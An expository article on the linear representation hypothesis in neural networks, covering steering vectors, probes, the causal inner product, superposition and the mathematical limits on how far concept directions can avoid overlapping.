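# The linear representation hypothesis and concept overlap: when the effect of an intervention is hard to predict

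## Concepts as directions and how researchers intervene on them

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a neural network encodes a concept, such as the sentiment of a sentence or whether a word refers to a man or a woman, as a direction in the space of its internal activity. A researcher who knows the direction should then be able to change the network's output by pushing the internal activity along it, without retraining the network. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

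Such interventions work less reliably than the linear representation hypothesis suggests. One explanation is that concept directions overlap, meaning they are not at right angles, so pushing a network's activations along one direction also moves them along others. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that because of this overlap, researchers cannot predict the outcome for a single input from the quantities they can measure.

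### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses the word "cat" as an example. A tokenizer replaces the word with a number, say 1777, and a lookup table turns that number into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which revises it using the other tokens in the text. A final step converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program selects one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

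An activation is the vector at one layer for one position in the text. Many steering experiments use Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. We can picture each of these activations as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the activation it receives, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes this briefly. If the stream holds (1, 0) and a layer contributes (0.5, 1), the next layer receives (1.5, 1). Researchers can therefore intervene easily by adding their own vector between two layers and letting the computation continue. The effect on the text is harder to predict because the remaining layers apply non-linear functions,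 so doubling the added vector may not double its effect.

### The dot product and the cosine

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (3, 4) and (1, 0), it is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. When one of the vectors has length 1, as (1, 0) does, the dot product is how far the other extends along it. Under the linear representation hypothesis, how far an activation extends along a concept's direction measures how strongly it expresses that concept.

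The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle. The vector (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so its cosine with (1, 0) is 3 / 5 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors), and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

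### The origin of the idea in word vectors

The idea that directions carry meaning became prominent after Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported regularities among the word vectors of a neural language model in 2013. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". If the two differences agree, one vector represents the difference between male and female, whichever pair of words it is computed from.

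Analogy tests made this observation measurable. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", the tester computes *b* − *a* + *c* and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. Accuracy was reportedly 75% with word vectors from a method called GloVe, but it fell below 30% on BATS, a larger benchmark. Lee and colleagues conclude that whether linear structure appears depends on the vectors, the test set and the linguistic relation. The king and queen example therefore shows only that some relations behave this way in some models.

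Word vector arithmetic also showed early on that concepts can overlap. Braun cites the result that "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse". Subtracting "man" and adding "woman" was meant to change only gender, but it also changed the profession because the gender direction in those vectors was not at right angles to the profession directions.

Early word-vector methods also gave each word a single vector regardless of context, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant the side of a river or a place to keep money. These vectors could not represent whether a statement is true or a reply is polite. Activations in modern language models vary with context, and researchers now search them for directions that correspond to truthfulness, refusal or flattery.

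### Tools for finding a direction

The simplest tool is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations from inputs with and without some property and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, adds a constant, and checks whether the total exceeds zero. The weights form a vector, which is a candidate for the concept's direction.

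Probing results depend heavily on how the researcher defines the property. Neel Nanda and colleagues probed a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Anyone who had tried only black and white might have concluded that the model did not encode the board linearly. Lee and colleagues stress that even a successful probe shows only that information is present in the activation. Determining whether the later layers use that information requires an intervention.

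*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) partly answered the question of whether an image classifier uses a concept by introducing the concept activation vector. To find the vector for "striped", an analyst gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, trains a linear classifier on their activations, and takes the vector perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. The analyst then calculates, for each picture of a zebra, whether an infinitely small step along this vector would raise the network's "zebra" score. The share of pictures for which it would indicates how much the network relies on stripes.

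Training on any two sets of pictures yields a vector, even if the sets are random, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, and rejected concepts whose scores were inconsistent across runs. They also noted that the vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from orthogonal, which they considered natural and even useful for fine comparisons. This overlap does little harm when the vectors are only used to describe a network, but it becomes a problem when someone wants to change one concept without changing a related one.

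Probes and concept activation vectors require the researcher to name the concept in advance, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations from a long list of components, with a penalty that keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one input. Each component has its own direction, and researchers work out afterwards what it responds to by looking at the text that activates it. In the small language model Pythia-70M, the method found a component for words that begin with "w". In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, it found one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers raised that component's value, the model wrote more about the bridge.

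### A steering intervention from start to finish

Raising the bridge component is an instance of steering, which means adding a vector, called the steering vector, to a model's activations as it runs in order to change its output. The most common way to obtain this vector is to subtract one set of activations from another, which requires no classifier or autoencoder. Turner and colleagues ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then added a multiple of the difference while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because". The model wrote "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" without the steering vector and a declaration of love with it.

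The prompts in a single pair differ in more than the intended concept, and the steering vector computed from them includes all of those differences. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over many pairs. One behavior they targeted was sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

The researchers began with multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. They made two prompts from each question, identical except for the answer letter at the end. Braun gives an example for a different behaviour, the preference for immediate rewards. The question offers ten dollars now or a hundred after a week, and one prompt ends with the letter for the ten dollars, the other with the letter for the hundred. The researchers ran the model on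 both prompts and recorded the residual stream at one layer, at the position of the answer letter. For each pair, they subtracted the activation for the prompt without the behaviour from the activation for the prompt with it to get a difference vector.

They then averaged these differences across pairs. Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of 4,096, and one pair gives (3, 1) − (1, 0) = (2, 1) while another gives (2, 4) − (0, 5) = (2, −1). The average is (2, 0). The second entries, which reflect peculiarities of the two questions, cancel, leaving the shared part. Subtracting the mean of the negative activations from the mean of the positive ones gives the same vector, hence the name difference of means. However, the average points about 27 degrees away from each pair's own difference vector, and Gao and colleagues' argument depends on the effect of this sideways deviation.

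To apply the vector, Panickssery and colleagues multiplied it by a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream at every position after the user's prompt:

steered activation = original activation + strength × steering vector

They tried every layer and found the largest effects in the 7-billion-parameter model at layer 13 and its neighbours. In one demonstration, the user proposed eating only dessert at every meal and asked for an opinion. With the sycophancy vector added at strength 2, the model called this "a great idea" and praised it for saving on cooking and washing up. At strength −2, the model declined to recommend the diet, citing the sugar, calories and fat.

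Averages over many questions are stronger evidence than a striking example, and they show that the effect of steering varies between behaviours. Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model gave to the answer matching each behaviour. For corrigibility, roughly the willingness to accept modification, it was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added once and 0.45 with it subtracted once. For sycophancy, the figures were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so on this test adding the vector slightly lowered the behaviour it was built to raise. Large multipliers also degraded the text, which limits how strongly the vector can be applied.

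### Three senses of "hard to predict"

Researchers who call the effect of steering hard to predict may mean different things. A language model's weights and input determine its calculations, so anyone with full access can run the steered model and read the output, apart from the random choice among likely tokens. "Hard to predict" must therefore mean hard to predict without running the steered model, using only information such as the steering vector and a few measured activations.

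In one sense, an intervention's effect is hard to predict when it includes a side effect that the researcher could calculate but has not. Suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which both have length 1 and have a cosine of 0.6. Adding (2, 0) to any activation raises its reading for the first concept by 2, as intended, but also raises its reading for the second by 1.2. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025) uses the cosine between concept vectors to measure this kind of entanglement. A researcher who knows both directions can predict these changes in the activation, but the model's output also depends on how later layers turn the shifted activation into words.

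The effect might instead depend on a hidden quantity that is not identifiable, meaning that the observations do not determine it uniquely. Suppose we add a third concept, with direction (0, 1), to the two above, and a researcher measures the difference vector (0.6, 0.8). One unit of the concept with direction (0.6, 0.8) would produce this vector, but so would 0.6 units of the concept at (1, 0) together with 0.8 units of the concept at (0, 1). Measuring the vector more precisely cannot distinguish these mixes, because both have the same sum. Gao and colleagues hold that the response to steering depends on the mix. That claim needs a separate argument, because the later layers receive the same sum either way.

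A similar but milder problem affects the directions themselves. Schut points out that the examples used to train a concept vector often vary in far fewer dimensions than the activation space has, so several different vectors separate the positive examples from the negative ones equally well. Researchers can narrow the choice by using better examples, such as adding red objects without stripes to the negative set for "striped". But if only the sum of a mix is observed, no choice of examples would distinguish two mixes with the same sum.

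Lastly, an effect can be fragile, meaning that a tiny change overturns it. The standard case is the adversarial example, an input with a change that people often cannot see but that flips a classifier's prediction. Even when nothing is hidden, a small error in measuring the input, or a small difference between two inputs, grows into a large difference in the output. More precise measurement would help. Steering may also be fragile. Braun reports, from earlier work by Daniel Tan and colleagues, that steering vectors often work poorly on prompts with minor rephrasing. This at most suggests fragility, since a rewording that looks minor to a reader may change the activation a lot.

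These senses call for different evidence and different remedies, and erratic steering in an experiment does not by itself show which sense applies. It follows directly from the dot product that overlap causes side effects of the calculable kind. Does overlap also make the outcome depend on a mix of concepts that cannot be determined from the measured vectors?

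## What the linear representation hypothesis claims, formally

Versions of the linear representation hypothesis differ on whether concept directions can overlap. The best-known mathematical version puts independent concepts at right angles by definition, while the version that made the phrase popular does not rule out overlap.

### The strong and weak forms

Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularised the phrase in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their claim was that neural networks represent features of the input (roughly, concepts) as directions in activation space. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, write this version as a sum:

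activation = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Each W is the direction of one concept, each x is how strongly the input expresses that concept, and b is a constant vector. The sum is well defined whatever the angles between the directions.

Elhage's wording leaves open whether every concept has a direction. Lee and colleagues credit Smith with separating two readings in 2024. On the strong reading, all the features a network uses are linear directions, so one clear counterexample refutes it. Researchers have reported several, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. On the weak reading, only some features are linear directions. No counterexample can refute this reading, because a defender can always reply that the concept in question isn't one of those features.

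Most papers that mention the hypothesis rely on the weak form. Lee and colleagues object that evidence for one concept in one model gives little reason to expect the same for another concept or another model. A shared label can also mislead, because studies may use it for different things. One team studied gender as the change from "king" to "queen", while another studied gender bias in sentences about a nurse.

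Their remedy is to state the model, the place in the network, the exact definition of the concept, and the dataset with every claim, so that the claim can be tested and found false. Researchers should also say whether they mean that the concept has formed or that the model uses it. A concept has formed if some linear function of the activation predicts it on that dataset with an average error below a stated tolerance. The model uses the concept if changing the activation changes the output in the way a change in the concept should.

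### Counterfactual pairs

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, replaced the loose wording with definitions and theorems. They start from the last step of a language model. Let λ(x) be the activation that the last layer produces for a text x, and let γ(y) be the output vector that the model stores for a token y. The softmax formula turns their dot products into probabilities:

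P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / (sum of exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)) over all tokens y′)

When we compare two tokens, the denominators cancel:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The left side is the log-odds of "queen" over "king", which is a linear function of the activation. The theorems about measuring and changing concepts all depend on this linearity.

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a hidden variable that is influenced by the context and influences the next word. For simplicity, the variable takes two values, such as male and female. A counterfactual pair is two words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English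 to French and English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot be switched to French and to Russian at once.

Researchers had used "linear representation" in three senses, and Park and colleagues set out to connect them. The subspace claim is that the difference vectors of all counterfactual pairs for a concept point in the same direction, though their lengths may vary. The measurement claim is that a linear probe can read the concept. The intervention claim is that adding a vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

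A made-up vocabulary of four words shows how these fit together. Its output vectors are (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (0.6, 0.8) for "roi" and (1.6, 0.8) for "reine". Going from male to female adds (1, 0) in both languages, and going from English to French adds (0.6, 0.8) for both sexes, so the subspace claim holds exactly. These are the two overlapping directions from the earlier side-effect example, with a cosine of 0.6.

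### From measuring a concept to changing it

If γ_W is the shared direction of a concept W, then by the log-odds formula, the log-odds of the second word over the first in any counterfactual pair equal a positive constant times λ(x)·γ_W. This means γ_W can be used as a probe to measure W. A trained probe can differ from γ_W. For example, if French texts were mostly about men, a probe trained to detect French could pick up that correlation, but a direction computed from word pairs would not.

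If we also steer with γ_W, overlap causes the kind of side effect that we can calculate. Suppose the activation in the toy example is (0, 0), so each word has a probability of 25%.

| Vector added to the activation | Probability of a female word | Probability of a French word |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% |
| (1, 0), the measuring direction | 73% | 65% |
| (1, −0.75) | 73% | 50% |

The vector (1, −0.75) has no side effect because its dot product with the French direction is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Its dot product with the gender direction is 1, the same as for (1, 0). Overlap between the measuring directions therefore causes no side effect here if the researcher knows both directions and steers with a vector orthogonal to the unwanted one.

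Park and colleagues define the steering direction, which we can write λ_W, through pairs of contexts rather than pairs of words. "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," are their example. Two contexts qualify only if they meet two conditions:

- The second context makes the target value, here female, more likely.
- For every concept Z that is causally separable from W, the probabilities of Z's values, given the value of W, are the same in both contexts.

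If the differences between all qualifying pairs share a direction, that direction is λ_W. By the log-odds formula, the second condition forces λ_W·γ_Z to be zero. Now add any multiple c of λ_W to any activation λ. With a standing for the positive constant of the word pair,

log-odds of Z = a(λ + cλ_W)·γ_Z = aλ·γ_Z + ac(λ_W·γ_Z) = aλ·γ_Z

The log-odds of Z do not change. Park and colleagues assume this rather than discover it in language models, since they admit only pairs of contexts that leave separable concepts unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly includes "causal selectivity", the requirement that other concepts keep their probabilities, in the definition of a linear representation.

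The theorem extends the immunity from the qualifying pairs to every context and every steering strength. It gives no reason to expect the same immunity when a researcher obtains the steering vector in another way, such as by averaging differences between answers to multiple-choice questions.

### The causal inner product

In the toy example, one vector measures gender and a different one changes it. Park and colleagues unify the two by using a different inner product, which changes how angles are calculated. An inner product is a generalised dot product, uᵀMv, in which the matrix M can stretch and tilt the space before u and v are compared. In the ordinary dot product, M is the identity matrix.

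Training does not determine which M is right. If we multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every activation by the inverse transpose of A, each dot product λ(x)·γ(y) stays the same, and so do the model's predictions, but the angles between concept directions can change.

Park and colleagues therefore choose M so that the directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal under the inner product it defines. They call any inner product with this property a causal inner product. They prove that such an M converts measuring directions into steering directions, so that Mγ_W = λ_W up to a positive factor. The proof requires that, in a space of d dimensions, each concept has d − 1 others that are causally separable from it and whose directions, together with its own, span the space.

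Finding M by comparing thousands of known concepts would be impractical. Park and colleagues assume instead that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept tells us nothing about its value for a separable concept. Knowing that a word is French, for example, should not help us guess whether it refers to a woman. This assumption ties M to the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how their entries vary together. It still leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for setting these. They make the simplest choice, which gives

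M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

For the four toy words, the covariance matrix has rows (0.34, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.16), and its inverse has rows (4, −3) and (−3, 8.5). Multiplying this inverse by the measuring direction (1, 0) gives (4, −3), which is four times the clean steering vector (1, −0.75). The recipe is exact here because the four words combine gender and language evenly. A real vocabulary combines concepts less evenly, and no M can make more than d concept directions mutually orthogonal.

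### Tests on Llama 2 and Gemma

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb endings, plurals, male to female, country to capital and several pairs of languages. For each concept, they averaged the vector differences for all word pairs but one and measured how far the remaining pair's difference extended along that average. They compared the results with those for 100,000 random word pairs. The concept pairs aligned with the average much better than the random pairs did for every concept except "thing to part", which has pairs such as "bus" and "seats". The subspace claim is therefore testable and can fail for a particular concept.

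They then built steering vectors from the word pairs alone, using M, and added them to last-layer activations. For the text "Long live the", the most likely next word was "king" before steering and "queen" at a strength of 0.2. At 0.3, "king" was no longer in the top five. The log-odds of "King" over "king" hardly changed, so steering gender had little effect on capitalisation.

Most of the 27 directions were also nearly orthogonal under M. In Llama 2, the ordinary dot product gave similar results, though the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many others. In Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, the pattern appeared under M but not under the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues took this as evidence that M reflects meaning.

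### The random-concept objection

Near-orthogonality is weak evidence if meaningless concepts have it too. Golechha and Nandi (2024) raised this objection in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, and Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. Their experiments addressed a follow-up paper by Park and co-authors, which uses the same inner product to study hierarchies such as mammals within animals.

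They ran the follow-up paper's code on two new sets of words, one of emotions and one of nonsense categories filled with random, unrelated objects. Joy and sadness were nearly orthogonal, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The nonsense categories gave the same result, and so did real animal words when random numbers replaced the model's trained output vectors.

One reason is that the cosine between two random vectors in a space of n dimensions averages zero and typically differs from zero by only about 1/√n. This is about 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B, so almost any two unrelated vectors look orthogonal. The other reason is that using Cov(γ)⁻¹ amounts to whitening, which evens out the spread of the output vectors in all directions and so brings them closer to right angles with each other.

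According to the critics, the follow-up paper's team replied that some contexts make both "joy" and "sad" more likely, so the two concepts are causally separable and should be orthogonal. The team also supplied results with better random controls. Golechha and colleagues still worried about steering, because if joy and sadness are orthogonal, subtracting one does not add the other.

Lee and colleagues also describe a published response. The response is that the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" is nearly orthogonal to the vector for "animal", but that this near-orthogonality disappears when a random vector replaces the vector for "animal". Lee and colleagues find the contrast nearly trivial because the vector for "mammal" is almost orthogonal to any random vector r, so subtracting r from it leaves a vector that points partly against r.

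The objection shows that near-orthogonality is not evidence of learned structure. Some of the departures from orthogonality that Park and colleagues reported, such as overlap among verb concepts, may also arise only because several of these concepts share words. The differences "accepts" − "accept" and "accepted" − "accept" would overlap even if the vectors for all three words were random. However, the objection does not affect the theorems, which hold whenever their assumptions do, or the finding that counterfactual pairs align better than random pairs.

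### Why training might produce directions

The softmax formula does not force "queen" − "king" to be parallel to "woman" − "man". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) derives this alignment from a simplified model of language. In the model, each text fixes the values of some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and each combination of values corresponds to one next token.

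In the simplest case, the log-odds of female over male do not depend on the other concepts, as happens when concepts are statistically independent. The log-odds formula then implies that the two differences have the same dot product with the activation of every text that leaves gender open. They can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of these activations.

Real language rarely satisfies this condition, so Jiang and colleagues also examine gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training. When a text determines the gender of the next word, the word of the wrong gender should have probability zero. Under softmax, its probability can only approach zero as the gap between the two words' scores grows. For a simplified version of this task with fixed activations, they prove that gradient descent turns the difference vectors of all pairs towards a single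 direction, so the cosines between them approach 1.

In simulations with three to seven concepts and as many dimensions as concepts, the average cosine between output differences for the same concept was between 0.97 and 1.00. In Llama 2, differences between contexts aligned with differences between words, as predicted, but more weakly. The simulated concepts also tended to be nearly orthogonal, even when they were statistically dependent, as long as there were enough dimensions. This fits the critics' point that near-orthogonality arises easily in high-dimensional spaces.

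Linear structure also depends on the training data. Lee and colleagues cite a study of two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, by Jack Merullo and colleagues. Merullo's team found linear structure for relations whose members often appear together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives.

### The theorems stop at the last layer

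The theorems of Park and colleagues, like those of Jiang and colleagues, apply only to the activation that feeds directly into the softmax formula. Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers. Researchers usually steer at those layers, as in the sycophancy experiments around layer 13. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a 28-layer model in which probing and steering for traits such as refusal and truthfulness worked best at layer 15. It is still an open problem why linear structure appears most clearly in the middle layers, which the theory does not cover.

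If we add cλ_W at the last layer, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" change by cλ_W·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). This expression does not depend on the context, so the shift is the same for every input, and we can calculate it in advance from the output vectors. If we add a vector at layer 13, the formula no longer applies, because the remaining layers transform the vector in ways that depend on the input. Any input-specific unpredictability must therefore come from those layers.

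The definitions also apply only to concepts that a single pair of tokens can express. Golechha and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to define sycophancy or truthfulness this way. Even the pair "king" and "queen" fits several concepts, including the step from one playing card to the next.

### Angles need a chosen metric

Yao and colleagues raise a difficulty that applies at any layer. Steering vectors and probes have the same number of entries, but a steering vector is a displacement and a probe is a function that computes a number from an activation, so they transform differently when we change coordinates.

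Suppose we double the second coordinate of every activation in the toy example. The steering vector (1, −0.75) becomes (1, −1.5), while the gender probe (1, 0) stays the same because it doesn't use the second coordinate. Their dot product is still 1, so steering changes the probe's reading by the same amount, but their cosine falls from 0.8 to about 0.55. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for turning probes into steering vectors stays consistent under every change of coordinates, except the useless rule that turns every probe into zero. Comparing a probe with a steering vector by cosine requires choosing a metric, which defines length and angle. Researchers often use the ordinary dot product without justifying that choice.

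Yao and colleagues accept the objection that a trained model has particular coordinates, so its angles are facts about that model. But they answer that these facts may be specific to one training run until someone shows that they recur in others.

On this view, the causal inner product is an openly stated choice of metric. Some of the researchers who proposed it have since questioned whether one fixed metric is enough. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) calls adding a probe to an activation a "type mismatch" and argues that the natural geometry of softmax is not flat. In one test on Gemma 3 4B, meant to change verbs such as "maintain" to "maintains", adding the probe directly also moved probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way.

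Their alternative, dual steering, converts the activation into the average output vector that the model's predictions imply, adds the probe to that vector, and converts the result back. They prove that, where a solution exists, this method reaches a given probe reading with the smallest possible change in the predicted distribution, by a standard measure. In the test on Gemma, probability moved directly from the original verbs to the target forms. However, the smallest possible change can still be nonzero, and the proof again covers only representations that feed a softmax.

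The causal version of the hypothesis thus requires orthogonality, which follows from its definition of the metric. Elhage's sum does not require it, and the sum's coefficients stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates. If a network has no more concepts than dimensions and the concepts' directions are linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others), some metric makes them all orthogonal. If it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions overlap under every metric.

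## Why concept directions must overlap, and what overlap does

Two concepts can overlap in meaning, in occurrence or in geometry. Every mammal is an animal, so "mammal" and "animal" overlap in meaning. Doctors and hospitals tend to appear in the same texts, so those concepts overlap in occurrence, although neither is a kind of the other. Concepts overlap in geometry when their directions are not at right angles, which is the kind of overlap discussed so far. Concepts that have nothing else in common can overlap this way because the space has too few dimensions for every direction to be at right angles to all the others.

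### Overlap in meaning

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* proposes how a model could store overlap in meaning. It uses formal concept analysis, a mathematical theory in which a concept consists of a set of objects and all the attributes those objects share. "Bird" might have the attributes "has feathers" and "lays eggs", and "eagle" might have both of these plus "can hunt". Requiring another attribute can remove objects from the set but can't add any, so every eagle is also a bird.

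In the geometric version, each attribute has a direction and a threshold. A word has the attribute if its vector extends far enough along the direction, so the qualifying vectors fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with several attributes is the region where their half-spaces intersect, and the region for "eagle" lies inside the region for "bird". Any two concepts have a meet, which is the region where both sets of attributes hold, and a join, which is the most specific concept that contains both. An ordering with these two operations is called a lattice.

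Regions can be nested even when the directions are orthogonal. Suppose (1, 0) encodes "is an animal" and (0, 1) encodes "produces milk", both with a threshold of zero. Animals then occupy the right half of the plane. Mammals, the animals that produce milk, occupy the upper right quarter, which is inside the animal region.

The lattice theorem holds for any table of objects and attributes, so the evidence depends on whether a model's table matches the real one. The tests used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and nouns from WordNet, a database that sorts words into categories. The directions predicted the nouns' attributes with F1 scores of about 70 to 83%, compared with 45 to 50% for a random baseline. F1 accounts for both false alarms and misses. Scores for predicting which concept contains which ranged from 57 to 77%. GPT-4o supplied the attributes and their labels, so the attribute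 scores partly measure agreement between language models.

*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the lattice method did little better than random guessing at finding such hierarchies in Gemma-2 and Gemma-3. However, the comparison used a modified version of the method that replaced the attribute directions with principal components, the directions along which the concept vectors vary most.

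In the lattice study, attributes with related meanings, such as "eat grasses" and "eat plants", had similar directions. This is weak evidence about how the model stores them, because the study computed each direction by comparing animals that have the attribute with animals that lack it. Two attributes that apply to nearly the same animals would get similar directions in almost any model.

### Overlap in occurrence

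*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that correlations in the data influence which directions overlap in small trained networks. Interference is the effect of overlap on reading or changing a concept. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, which occurs between unrelated concepts that share dimensions, from structural interference, which reflects real relationships in the data.

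When concepts occur together, their strengths can still be read accurately even if their directions overlap. Suppose two concepts have directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6 and always appear together at equal strength. When both have strength 1, the dot product of the activation with each direction is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, and dividing by 1.6 gives the correct strength. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this constructive interference and notes that it works less well on inputs whose correlations differ from those in the training data.

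Steering can create such inputs. If a researcher adds only the first concept's direction at strength 1, the corrected readings rise by 1 / 1.6 = 0.625 for the first concept and 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375 for the second. A later layer that relies on the usual correlation would respond as if both concepts were partly present.

### At most *d* directions can be orthogonal

A space with *d* dimensions has room for at most *d* mutually orthogonal nonzero vectors, whichever inner product defines the angles. To prove this, take nonzero vectors v₁, …, vₙ that are mutually orthogonal under some inner product ⟨·,·⟩, and suppose that a combination of them gives zero:

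c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ = 0

Taking the inner product of both sides with v₁ eliminates every term except the first, leaving c₁⟨v₁, v₁⟩ = 0. Since v₁ is nonzero, ⟨v₁, v₁⟩ is positive, so c₁ must be zero. The same argument applies to the other coefficients. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and a *d*-dimensional space contains at most *d* linearly independent vectors.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the limit with a point in three-dimensional space and three concepts, each of which flips the sign of one coordinate. Each flip can happen without the others, so the concepts are causally separable. In three dimensions, their directions are orthogonal. If a network represents all three concepts in two dimensions, no causal inner product can make their directions mutually orthogonal. They conclude that intervening on one concept inevitably affects others.

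The limit guarantees at least one overlapping pair, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not guarantee that every concept overlaps another. If the three directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), a researcher can steer the first concept without affecting the other two.

In the example of gender and French, the remedy for overlap was to steer with a vector orthogonal to the unwanted measuring direction. This fails if the target's measuring direction is a combination of the other concepts' measuring directions, because a vector orthogonal to all of those is also orthogonal to the target's. With more than *d* concepts, at most *d* − 1 can avoid this problem, because their directions must be independent of each other and of all the remaining directions, which span at least one dimension. With 20,480 concepts in 2,048 dimensions,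 a researcher could steer at most 2,047 of them without changing any other concept's reading.

These limits matter for language models only if the models store more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) say in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that superposition appears necessary because generating text requires so many concepts.

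### The smallest possible overlap

The Welch bound gives the minimum overlap for *n* vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions when *n* is larger than *d*. If we square the cosine of every pair, average the squares and take the square root, the result is at least

√[(n − d) / (d(n − 1))]

The proof uses the Gram matrix, the *n*-by-*n* table of all the cosines:

1. Each vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the diagonal entries add up to *n*. The matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes, have the same sum.
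2. The vectors have only *d* dimensions, so at most *d* eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when they all equal n/d, which gives n²/d.
3. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries. Subtracting the *n* ones on the diagonal leaves at least n²/d − n = n(n − d)/d.
4. Dividing by the n(n − 1) entries off the diagonal and taking the square root gives the bound.

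For three vectors in two dimensions, the bound is 0.5. Three directions at 120 degrees to each other reach it, since each pair has a cosine of −0.5. The bound holds under any inner product, as long as the same inner product is used to measure length.

The forced overlap is much smaller in high dimensions. For 20,480 concepts in Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions, the bound on the cosine is about 0.021, an angle of 88.8 degrees. That is almost as large as the typical cosine between random directions, so training could hardly reduce the average overlap below the random level. Training could still reduce the overlap of the worst pairs, because the largest cosine among 210 million pairs of random directions would be about 0.13.

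Small overlaps add up when many concepts are active. The reading of one concept includes its own strength plus a contribution from every other active concept whose direction overlaps with it. Shi and colleagues call these contributions cross-talk. Suppose 100 other concepts are active at strength 1, with typical overlaps of 0.021 and random signs. The contributions partly cancel, so the total cross-talk is typically about √100 × 0.021, or 0.2. If all the signs agreed, it would be 100 × 0.021, or 2.1, about twice the reading that a concept active at strength 1 would produce by itself.

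Even cross-talk of 0.2 causes errors when there are many concepts to read. Suppose a detector reports every concept whose reading exceeds 0.5. If the cross-talk follows a bell curve, the readings of about 0.9% of the absent concepts exceed this threshold, which produces roughly 170 false alarms, more than the 100 concepts that are present.

Small overlaps also add up in steering. Adding one concept's direction at strength 1 raises that concept's reading by 1 and typically changes each of the other readings by about 0.021. Any particular side effect is likely to be negligible, but the squares of all the side effects sum to at least n/d − 1 = 9 on average across concepts, compared with 1 for the intended change.

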